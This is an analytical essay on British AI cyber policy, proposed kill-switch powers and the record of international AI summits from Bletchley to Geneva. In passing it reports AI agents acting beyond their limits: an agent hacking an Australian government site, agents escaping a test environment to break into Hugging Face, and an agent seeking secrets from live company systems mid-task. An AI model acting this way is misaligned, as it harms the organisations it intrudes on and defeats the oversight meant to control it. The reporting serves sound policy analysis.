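On 12 October the British government announced measures against AI-related attacks in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). In two pilots, officials had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government computer systems, and they will now extend the programme. The figure is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many remain.

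AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which officials think could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Officials will look at how companies could report near misses. Much of the package consists of matters to "explore", so in October Britain was only beginning to write an emergency plan and was not yet practising one.

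Narayan said on the same day that a breach of Britain's defences was "likely, if not inevitable". He pointed to Australia, where a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked a government website and reached private data. Less than seven weeks later, a cyberattack forced some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. The department continued to pay benefits and pensions, and by 30 November had found no evidence of lost data. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools were used, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that no completed forensic investigation had confirmed this. Burnham ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

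On 16 November, a House of Lords committee had already warned that the country was "underprepared" and that the government "appears complacent", according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, had told the committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". His assessment is stronger evidence than criticism from an opposition party because he helps run the defences he was describing. ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* reports that the committee recommended a Cabinet minister for national resilience. The Cabinet Office replied that it was already working to strengthen resilience across government and society.

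So far, AI has mainly helped attackers do familiar things faster and more cheaply. The NCSC dealt with 337 incidents in its latest review, and most successful attacks exploited well-known weaknesses, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). The agency saw no AI use that made a new class of attack possible, but it received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Installing security updates promptly and keeping backups are therefore worthwhile however AI develops. Britain has neglected this work for years, and a new AI strategy cannot quickly make up for that neglect. The government plans to publish a delayed National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

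### New legal powers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the government's main legal response. Ministers introduced it in 2025, but Parliament had not passed it by the end of November 2026. The bill would require essential services such as energy, water and health to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also regulate data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the centre serves only its owner, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

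The bill does not cover most of the public sector. After the attack on the pensions department, the government promised only to review whether the rules should apply to its own services. Lord Birt argued for a single cyber regulator that could recommend adding new sectors as threats emerged, but the government rejected the idea.

In October the government added a clause on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help officials learn how AI-related incidents happen, and ministers will set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry. Commentators disagree about how much it would change. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith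 thinks Parliament had too little time to examine such broad powers. Companies might also delay releases in Britain, which depends on American and Chinese models for its cyber defence. Smith cites research that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Those delays happened before the clause was added, so they can't show how many more it would cause.

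In *Cyber security*, Miller, the technology chief of the security company HelmGuard, thinks the clause does too little. Miller says it lets the government gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, but many businesses never had such oversight. One of HelmGuard's own agents tried to obtain secrets from the company's live systems late in an otherwise routine task, and the company's defences stopped it. The bill would not require a company to report a near miss like that. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

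Both critics could be right, because a clause can give ministers wide discretion and still fail to cover the most useful early warnings. A duty to report serious near misses would address Miller's complaint without requiring the government to inspect foreign companies.

### Should ministers be able to shut AI down?

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order a data centre or AI system to shut down if it posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge an order in the High Court. Before reopening, an operator would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring.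 Eleven MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, supported the amendment.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September. He presented it as a last resort that would let an accountable government halt a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. He argued that ministers have no clear legal power to order such a shutdown.

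The UK government rejected a call for a "kill switch" on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). The government argued that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Officials said they were considering other targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

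The British government is right that its orders couldn't stop a system running in Texas or Shenzhen. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so a dangerous new model would probably run abroad first. If it attacked Britain from there, disconnecting the networks under attack would help more than closing British data centres.

However, Clement-Jones wanted ministers to be able to stop the systems within their reach, not to turn off AI everywhere. An attack from a British data centre would be worth stopping even if similar systems kept running elsewhere. Such an attack is becoming easier to imagine, because private investors have committed £45 billion to British data centres since July 2024. The spokesperson did not address his point that ministers lack the legal power to stop such systems.

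The government could have stressed the practical difficulties more. Ministers would need to know which data centre was hosting the system, and players in the RAND exercises thought even the United States lacked the means to find compromised machines. A data centre may also serve hospitals and banks, so a mistaken order could do serious damage. Advance notice and a court challenge would protect operators from misuse of the power, but a system that could copy itself might use the delay to escape. One solution would be to let an order take effect at once and require a judge to review it within days.

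Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, supports a shutdown power but considers it insufficient. He argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that foreign technology companies and their governments can already cut off services that Britain relies on. Civo would gain if more British customers chose domestic suppliers, but the White House's temporary ban on sharing models suggests that the dependence is real.

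A narrow power over facilities in Britain seems worth having, mainly because it would bring equipment and exercises with it. A minister could seek emergency legislation during an attack, but there would not be time to install equipment or train staff. Burnham has since called for international agreement that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", though his government has so far refused the most direct legal means of stepping in at home.

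### Jobs and allies

Britain's plans for jobs and incomes are much less developed than its cyber plans. Narayan promised in October that the government would never leave working people to bear the cost of change. Neither the October measures nor the November announcement included changes to benefits or taxes to support that promise, although the government's own scientists describe widespread job losses in two of their five scenarios. In December the Institute for Government, a think tank, published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026).

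Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He accepts that the world needs to act before the group's leaders meet that November. An October amendment to the cyber bill may make international cooperation harder, because it limits information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. There are good security reasons for the limit, but officials would need another legal route to exchange technical details with China or India in an emergency.

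### The United States and China

The American government has far more influence over frontier companies than Britain does because most of them are in the United States. It uses that influence mainly through informal arrangements. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with developers, and companies agreed to a voluntary code at the White House in September 2026. A voluntary code takes much less time to produce than a law, but a company can abandon it just when a rival's progress makes safety a competitive disadvantage. The ban on sharing models with Britain suggests that the White House can also be forceful when it chooses.

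According to the Washington Examiner, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose position could help it bring together intelligence about AI threats. Its effect on emergency response will depend on its authority over other agencies and on whether they practise together. Members of Congress have proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", but it was still at a very early stage in September.

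China revised its national emergency plan in 2025 to cover risks from AI, which meets one item on the emergency checklist in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. The Chinese government would probably face fewer legal obstacles than Britain's if it ordered a data centre to close. But according to the Government Office for Science, China leads in open-weight AI, models that companies publish for others to run on their own computers. The government would have less control over these models once people had downloaded them, because it could not recall every copy.

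### Countries without laboratories or testers

Rich countries have about 500 incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and other computer emergencies, while poor countries have six. These counts don't measure the teams' quality, and rich countries need more teams because they have more computer systems to protect. But with only six teams among them, most poor countries have none.

Such a country would need foreign help to confirm a warning from an AI company or find an agent inside its networks. Having no AI industry would not keep it safe. The agent that broke into the Australian website belonged to an American company, and an attack could reach a ministry in a poor country just as easily.

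A government in this position has little reason to build its own version of AISI. It would gain more from a small response team, a list of services that staff can run by hand, and an agreement with a foreign institute that can interpret test results. The Government Office for Science expects countries outside the frontier to depend heavily on partnerships and access to technology. Britain's difficulty in getting American models suggests that these countries should make such agreements with more than one partner.

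### Which steps came from summits?

Bletchley led most directly to the testing institutes. Most of the measures from 2026 have other origins.

| Step | Immediate cause | Connection to a summit |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | British preparations for Bletchley | Direct |
| American testing centre | The Biden administration announced its predecessor during Bletchley | Direct |
| British scenarios for 2030 | Government research on frontier AI in 2023 | Possible |
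| AI minister's seat in Cabinet | Burnham's reorganisation | None apparent |
| AI clause in the cyber bill | Incidents involving AI agents | None apparent |
| Review of departments' cyber defences | Attack on the pensions department | None apparent |
| AI Cabinet committee | Burnham's concern about self-improving AI | Indirect, through AISI's advice |

The summits' influence is hardest to judge for the scenarios. Officials drafted the first set in the same year as the Bletchley summit, and the original *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* concentrated on frontier AI, which was also the summit's subject. But officials might have done the same work without a summit, because ministers needed it.

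According to Miller, people widely believe that the House of Lords added AI agents to the bill because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Public opinion was also changing. In a YouGov poll that The National reported in September, one in three British people named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier.

Bletchley still influenced these decisions indirectly. By the time the danger became urgent in 2026, a government institute had spent three years testing models, and its directors could give Burnham a judgement that did not come from the companies, but he had to create the Cabinet committee himself.

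## How does a summit produce results?

Before ministers meet at a summit, officials have usually settled most of the declaration, and companies and governments have prepared their announcements. The meeting lasts only a few days. Preparations for the Geneva summit of June 2027 began in 2023, when the Swiss minister Albert Rösti told other governments at Bletchley Park that Switzerland would like to host one.

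### A country volunteers

No rule determines who hosts the next AI summit. There is only an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Swiss ministry UVEK. In June 2025, Switzerland's cabinet backed the idea of hosting a summit, and officials then worked with India, the host before them. President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that Geneva would host the next summit, as Swissinfo (2026) reported.

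Governments volunteer to host summits partly for national reasons. UVEK wanted to show off Swiss AI research and encourage small firms to use the technology. It also wanted to protect Geneva's position as a centre for international organisations, because UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York and Gulf states were trying to attract the same organisations. In September 2026 Rösti said the main aim was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

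A summit could meet all these aims without preparing anyone for AGI. But national ambition also leads governments to spend money and political effort on hosting. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warn that letting hosts shape their own event brings high-level engagement, which stricter common rules could weaken. One co-author, Henry de Zoete, is now one of the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute.

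The Geneva summit will cost less than earlier summits. The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million, roughly a seventh of the CHF 43 million that UVEK says Britain spent (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The Swiss cabinet ruled out extra federal money, so two ministries offered CHF 3.4 million from their existing budgets and officials sought about CHF 2 million more, mostly from cantons, companies, foundations and universities. Switzerland would have dropped the plan without this additional funding. The government says that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcome.

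The budget also affects who attends. Switzerland is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI, because UVEK expected presidents and prime ministers to add several million francs in security and protocol costs. The ministry accepted that leaders attract more attention, but thought this mattered less in a country without a powerful president. The papers do not discuss another drawback, which is that a digital minister can endorse a declaration but usually cannot commit the finance ministry or the intelligence services, which would have to do much of the work.

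### The host sets the agenda

When Ambassador Thomas Schneider spoke for Switzerland in New Delhi, the government had not decided what its summit would be about. Organisers held an invitation-only roundtable in April and took written suggestions through an open call, then sent the results to the government, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. In August the cabinet chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, the cabinet's delegate, coordinates the preparations, recruits senior participants and proposes initiatives for the summit to launch.

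An agenda this broad allows discussion of AGI but doesn't require it. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that members of all six groups in the Swiss parliament wanted the government to be more ambitious and to put global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit. Their motions would instruct the government to work there towards international minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. On 19 November the government said, without giving reasons, that it was willing to accept the motions, but the National Council, the lower house, still has to vote on them, according to Cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*.

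A few days earlier, the government had rejected a bolder motion to use the Geneva summit to start a process towards a binding treaty on severe AI risks, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). So by late November the government was willing to seek common standards, but not to use the summit to start work on a treaty. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, credits the parliamentary campaign with making the government more ambitious after it hesitated. Andrey helped lead that campaign and so has reason to credit it, but the government's tone did change. That change binds only Switzerland, and the other participants have not agreed to any standards.

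### Officials negotiate a text

Officials, including "sherpas" (the personal representatives whom leaders appoint to prepare a summit), do most of the negotiating. Usually the host circulates a draft and other governments propose changes. Officials keep disputed passages open until they find wording everyone can accept. If they fail, they can refer the passage to their ministers or delete it, and deleting it is much easier than referring it when the summit is a week away.

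Texts that need everyone's agreement tend to be weak because they can be no stronger than the least willing government will accept. Suppose ten governments rate possible declarations from 0, for good wishes, to 10, for binding limits with inspections. Nine would sign anything up to 6, and one would sign nothing stronger than 2. The strongest text that all ten will sign is a 2, although the average limit is 5.6. An eleventh government might lower that result but could not raise it. If *n* governments had limits scattered evenly and at random across the scale, the strongest text they would all sign would average 10/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.9 for ten governments and 0.2 for fifty.

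In practice, a reluctant government may accept stronger wording in return for something else, such as access to computing power, or because it doesn't want to be the only one refusing. Such bargaining works less well on a government that loses little by walking away, and on frontier AI the United States has the least to lose.

Consensus also affects which subjects reach the draft. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) said that Switzerland would first look for areas with "a shared vision and a willingness to make progress together". This is a sensible way to avoid a failed summit, but officials may then set aside the most contentious questions, such as who could order a halt to dangerous AI research, before anyone has tried to negotiate them.

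A host can go ahead without the objectors, as France did in Paris when the United States and Britain declined to sign. The remaining governments may then agree on more, but a declaration on frontier AI is worth much less without the United States. To reduce this problem, Velasco and colleagues propose dividing the summit. A core group of about 16 governments, including China and the United States, would negotiate on advanced AI, while a larger meeting would discuss its public benefits. A group of 16 has fewer potential objectors than a group of 100, but it would still include the governments that are hardest to persuade.

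### Announcements, endorsement and follow-up

Companies and individual governments can make announcements at a summit without anyone else's agreement, so the most specific promises often appear outside the declaration. A summit gives these promises a large audience, and the host can press a company for months to bring something worth announcing. Governments can also use the publicity for other ends. In Paris, according to UVEK, they tried to outbid one another with promises of AI investment running to hundreds of billions.

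Leaders or ministers then endorse the declaration, and the next host becomes largely responsible for following it up. Rösti wants Geneva to produce a joint declaration that governments develop further a year later, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will be the host by then and could choose different priorities. Rösti also favours minimal regulation and wants companies to set many of the standards themselves, so a later host that prefers stricter rules might not want to build on the Geneva text.

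Velasco and colleagues propose a small permanent team that would serve successive hosts and track earlier promises. Three hosts at a time would plan the agenda together, and participants would choose each host two years ahead. Switzerland and the Emirates have already had some advance notice. The team would still have to persuade each new host to spend time on commitments that a previous host had taken credit for.

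### How can a meeting change what people do?

A summit can change how companies and governments behave, even though it cannot order them to do anything. It can give them shared facts, a deadline, a public promise to keep, or a personal connection with someone they may need later.

Shared facts matter because they let governments that disagree about policy start from the same evidence. The Bletchley summit commissioned an international scientific report on advanced AI so that delegates would not have to rely on each company's description of its own models. Agreeing on the facts doesn't settle what to do about them, and well-informed people can look at the same evidence and still make forecasts of AGI that differ by decades. But a minister who has endorsed a report on a danger will find it harder to deny that danger to parliament.

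The effect of a deadline is easier to observe. At Seoul, governments persuaded companies to promise to present frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit nine months later. A company's safety staff could then tell their managers the work had to be finished by February. Velasco and colleagues think summits strengthened these teams within their companies. They drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, who knew the negotiations well but had an interest in believing their work had succeeded.

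Promises work only if outsiders can check them. "We will publish our risk thresholds by February" is easy to check, whereas "We will promote trustworthy AI" is so vague that it is almost impossible to break. Negotiators who want a promise to matter need the text to include a date, a named organisation and a visible action, even if that means choosing a less impressive subject.

Personal contact is the hardest benefit to measure. It might matter most in an emergency like the one in RAND's exercises, because officials who had already met would find it easier to call each other. But the players in those exercises represented national security officials, whereas the Geneva summit is mainly for ministers responsible for AI. Switzerland could invite the people who would handle an emergency to a separate working session, which would cost far less than hosting their presidents.

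### What did the nuclear summits do differently?

President Barack Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in 2010, a year after calling for the world to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016, with about 50 countries at each meeting. The summits had the narrow purpose of keeping highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb, away from terrorists.

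The joint communiqués of the Nuclear Security Summits were voluntary and needed general agreement, so they had the same weakness as AI declarations. To get around this, the organisers asked each leader to bring a national pledge, sometimes called a "house gift". In 2010 Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit. The last of it left the country in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul.

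From 2012, groups of countries also brought joint pledges known as "gift baskets", which any participant could join and none could veto. In The Hague, 35 countries promised to follow the security recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and to let foreign experts periodically review their arrangements. Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out at first. A consensus rule would have let any of them block the pledge. Without one, the other countries went ahead, and China and India joined later.

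At the final summit, Obama said that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries. That was enough for more than 150 nuclear weapons. The summits were not solely responsible, because an American programme had been collecting such material since 2004, but cases like Ukraine's suggest that they sped up the work. The summits did much less about military stocks, which contain most of the world's weapons-usable material.

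The series ended in 2016, as Obama prepared to leave office. Russia had already said it would not attend the last meeting, after its relations with the West collapsed over Ukraine. Leaders handed the remaining work to the IAEA, the UN, Interpol and two international partnerships, and a group of officials from about 40 countries continued to meet.

AI summits could copy gift baskets easily. It would be much harder to copy the conditions that made them work.

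Inspectors can count nuclear material, so they can confirm when a reactor has shipped out all its enriched uranium. An AI model is a file, and deleting one copy doesn't show whether others exist. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments could count the hardware instead. The largest training runs need huge, visible data centres, and many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting states control. Belfield accepts that the argument would be weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for these large facilities. Inspectors would also learn little from the hardware about what a model can do. A gift basket for AI could still use numbers, such as how many of a company's models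 outside testers had examined before staff began using them.

The nuclear summits also built on existing law. Countries had signed a convention on protecting nuclear material in 1980 and agreed to strengthen it in 2005, but too few had ratified the changes for them to take effect. The summits pressed leaders to ratify, and the amendment took effect in May 2016. The IAEA already had technical guidance and expert staff to help. AI has no comparable treaty on extreme risks. The closest Schneider could offer in New Delhi was the Council of Europe's AI convention, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and had not yet entered into force.

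Obama sponsored the nuclear series throughout, and the United States paid for much of the moving of the material. The AI series has changed hosts at every meeting. Rishi Sunak, who called the first summit, lost office eight months later, and his successors had no duty to continue his agenda. Frequent changes of host make it harder to pursue a single goal for six years, but they also mean that the series does not depend on one politician. Its next two hosts are already known.

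### The gaps between summits are growing

AI summits have become less frequent. The table counts from the opening day of each summit to the opening day of the next.

| Summits | Days between openings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park to Seoul | 202 | 6.6 |
| Seoul to Paris | 265 | 8.7 |
| Paris to New Delhi | 371 | 12.2 |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 490 | 16.1 |

Each gap between summits is 30% to 40% longer than the one before. In 2024 Belfield still expected a summit every six to twelve months. Conference planning influenced the choice of June 2027 more than AI did. NDTV reported that Switzerland will hold the summit back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's telecommunications agency. UVEK expected this to save money because many of the relevant people would already be in Geneva.

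Meanwhile AI has improved faster. Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, two months after the New Delhi summit, a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically did so for $168.

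The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Models progressed from the institute's easiest network to its hardest in about eight months, all between two summits. When the institute published the result, the Geneva summit was 202 days away, as long as the gap between the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

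A longer gap between summits matters, as the institute's figures on the length of hacking tasks that models can complete show. That length would grow about 1.8-fold over a gap of 6.6 months at the older doubling time of eight months, and about ninefold between New Delhi and Geneva at a doubling time of five months. If officials drafted a text around what models could do in early 2026, AI systems would be very different by the time ministers endorsed it.

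Holding full summits more often would not solve this by itself. Ministers have limited time, and officials with only three months to negotiate might agree on even less. Velasco and colleagues suggest keeping the summits annual and adding smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts, who could check progress on earlier promises and respond to new evidence. Negotiators can also write a declaration that stays current for longer. It could name testing institutes to update the list of dangerous abilities, instead of fixing that list in the text, and specify what governments will do when a model reaches a threshold. Rösti plans to develop the Geneva declaration further after a year. Without such a provision, the text would stay unchanged until then, while the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone would become about five times as long if they kept doubling in length every five months.

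## What did the four summits agree, and why did their subject change?

In November 2023, 28 countries jointly warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. In February 2026, 26 of them endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". Between those dates, governments set themselves a deadline for proposing thresholds for severe AI risks and missed it. The term "artificial general intelligence" does not appear in the Bletchley, Seoul or New Delhi texts.

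| Text | Who endorsed it | Risks named | Main promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; also bias, privacy and deceptive content | Build a shared understanding of frontier risks, and national policies to deal with them | None, beyond meeting again in 2024 |
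| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | AI risks in general | Support safety institutes and joint research | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight or copies itself | Identify thresholds for severe risk | Proposals before the Paris summit of February 2025 |
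| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union on the day, but not the United States or Britain | Inequality, concentrated markets, energy use and threats to reliable information | Widen access to AI and study its effects on work and energy | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China | Only "potential security aspects" and AI's demand for energy and resources | Cooperate through voluntary schemes for access, skills and science | None |

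### Bletchley Park: a warning from both Washington and Beijing

The first three paragraphs of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) cover AI's benefits and its everyday risks, such as bias and loss of privacy. The fourth covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", because people might misuse these models or the models might not do what people intended. Governments added that nobody fully understood what the models could do, which made the risks hard to predict.

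*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the Bletchley Declaration as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Governments agreed to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. China and the United States could therefore agree that the danger existed without agreeing on any rules.

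In the declaration, governments also addressed the gap between rich and poor countries by welcoming policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Access to AI was therefore on the agenda from the start.

### Seoul: a promise with a date

Six months later in Seoul, government leaders and ministers issued separate texts. Belfield says the summits had two tracks, a large one that included China and a smaller one for American allies. The leaders' declaration came from the smaller group and treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, which shows that the agenda was already widening in May 2024.

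The ministers described the dangers more specifically than participants at any other summit. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

They then planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. They aimed to develop proposals "for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit in France", according to the text on the Australian government's website. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* described this more boldly, saying that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers had promised only to work on proposals, and they put no country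 or organisation in charge of writing them.

China took part in the discussions but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, were also missing from the list of signatories, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

### What became of the thresholds?

Between August and October 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a public consultation on risk thresholds for frontier AI and surveyed 166 experts. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, an OECD panel was still discussing whether thresholds "could be a useful way" to put a shared understanding of frontier risk into practice, according to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to convene the experts, as the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes.

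The statement that governments endorsed in Paris a few days later set no thresholds. In August, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported the survey's results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* and wrote that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), published in January, found that there was still no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. By then some companies had published thresholds, but each had chosen its own.

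Part of the reason is technical. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points to phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which means real help to someone building a biological weapon. The phrase describes the right worry but includes no number a regulator could enforce.

Suppose officials ask two groups of novices to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, giving one group an AI model and the other only a search engine. If 15% succeed with the model and 10% without it, the model adds five successes for every hundred people who try. That increase might be tolerable for petty fraud but not for the release of a pandemic virus. Governments would have to agree on the test, how many people might attempt the crime, how much harm one success would do and how much risk to accept. Scientists can help with the first three questions, but how much risk to accept is a political decision.

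Politics mattered at least as much, because governments could have published a rough first version and corrected it later. Nobody was responsible for producing a draft, so nobody had to explain why there wasn't one when the deadline passed.

The ministers had chosen sensibly which dangers to watch for. Two years after they warned about AI that gets around safeguards, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Governments had no common standard for deciding whether that incident was severe, or how to respond if it was.

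### Paris: two refusals for different reasons

The Paris statement, on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", called for urgent action on inequality and for help to developing countries. According to ThePrint, 58 countries, including China, endorsed it, along with the EU and the African Union. Governments praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the companies' promises, but added nothing on catastrophic risk.

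A draft of the Paris summit's statement had leaked by the first morning. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the draft "vague" and "fluffy" and says it mentions the aims of Bletchley only in passing. The Times reported that the United States had demanded that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, France met the first demand but not the second, since the published title includes "Sustainable".

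The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit "I am not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked burdensome regulation. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement. Britain also declined, but its stated objection was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected Britain was following the United States, which the government denied.

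Stronger wording on security might have satisfied Britain's stated objection, but it would probably have made the United States even less likely to sign. France therefore had no obvious compromise that both countries would have signed.

### New Delhi: almost everyone signs

India won back both countries with a text that was easier to accept. The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Governments "take note of" most of its initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without promising to support them. The initiatives include a charter on spreading access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and a set of principles for retraining workers.

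Governments' language about AI risk became less urgent between Bletchley and New Delhi. At Bletchley, they called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent". In New Delhi, when models were much more capable, they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

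Officials had settled this wording before the summit opened on 16 February. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, lacks the list of countries but otherwise differs from the final version only in small corrections.

The Indian government nevertheless published the declaration a day later than expected, with more signatories but no change of substance. On Friday 20 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number", he said, as reported in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

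That effort also explains why published counts differ:

- On 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, as Malay Mail (2026) reported. This gives the total of 88 in some accounts.
- By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
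- The list on the Indian embassy's website has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two.

The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) leaves out the fund and so counts 89 countries and the EU. An Indian government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), still gave the total as 91 in late March.

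The declaration's signatories include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. Getting these governments to endorse the same text is an achievement, but they could all sign because the text required almost nothing of them. Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

### The executives' forecasts and the official text

The company heads at New Delhi described a much more dramatic future. Sam Altman spoke of early superintelligence within a couple of years, and Demis Hassabis of AGI within five. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, contrasts these forecasts with the summit's "notably mild" declaration, much of it in aspirational language from earlier UN resolutions. The companies' promises at the summit were also milder than those they had made in Seoul.

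If Altman's forecast is right, governments may have only one more summit, in Geneva, before early superintelligence arrives. Ministers had good reason not to take that forecast as fact, but they could still have asked their testing institutes to report on how close such systems were, and the declaration contains no such request.

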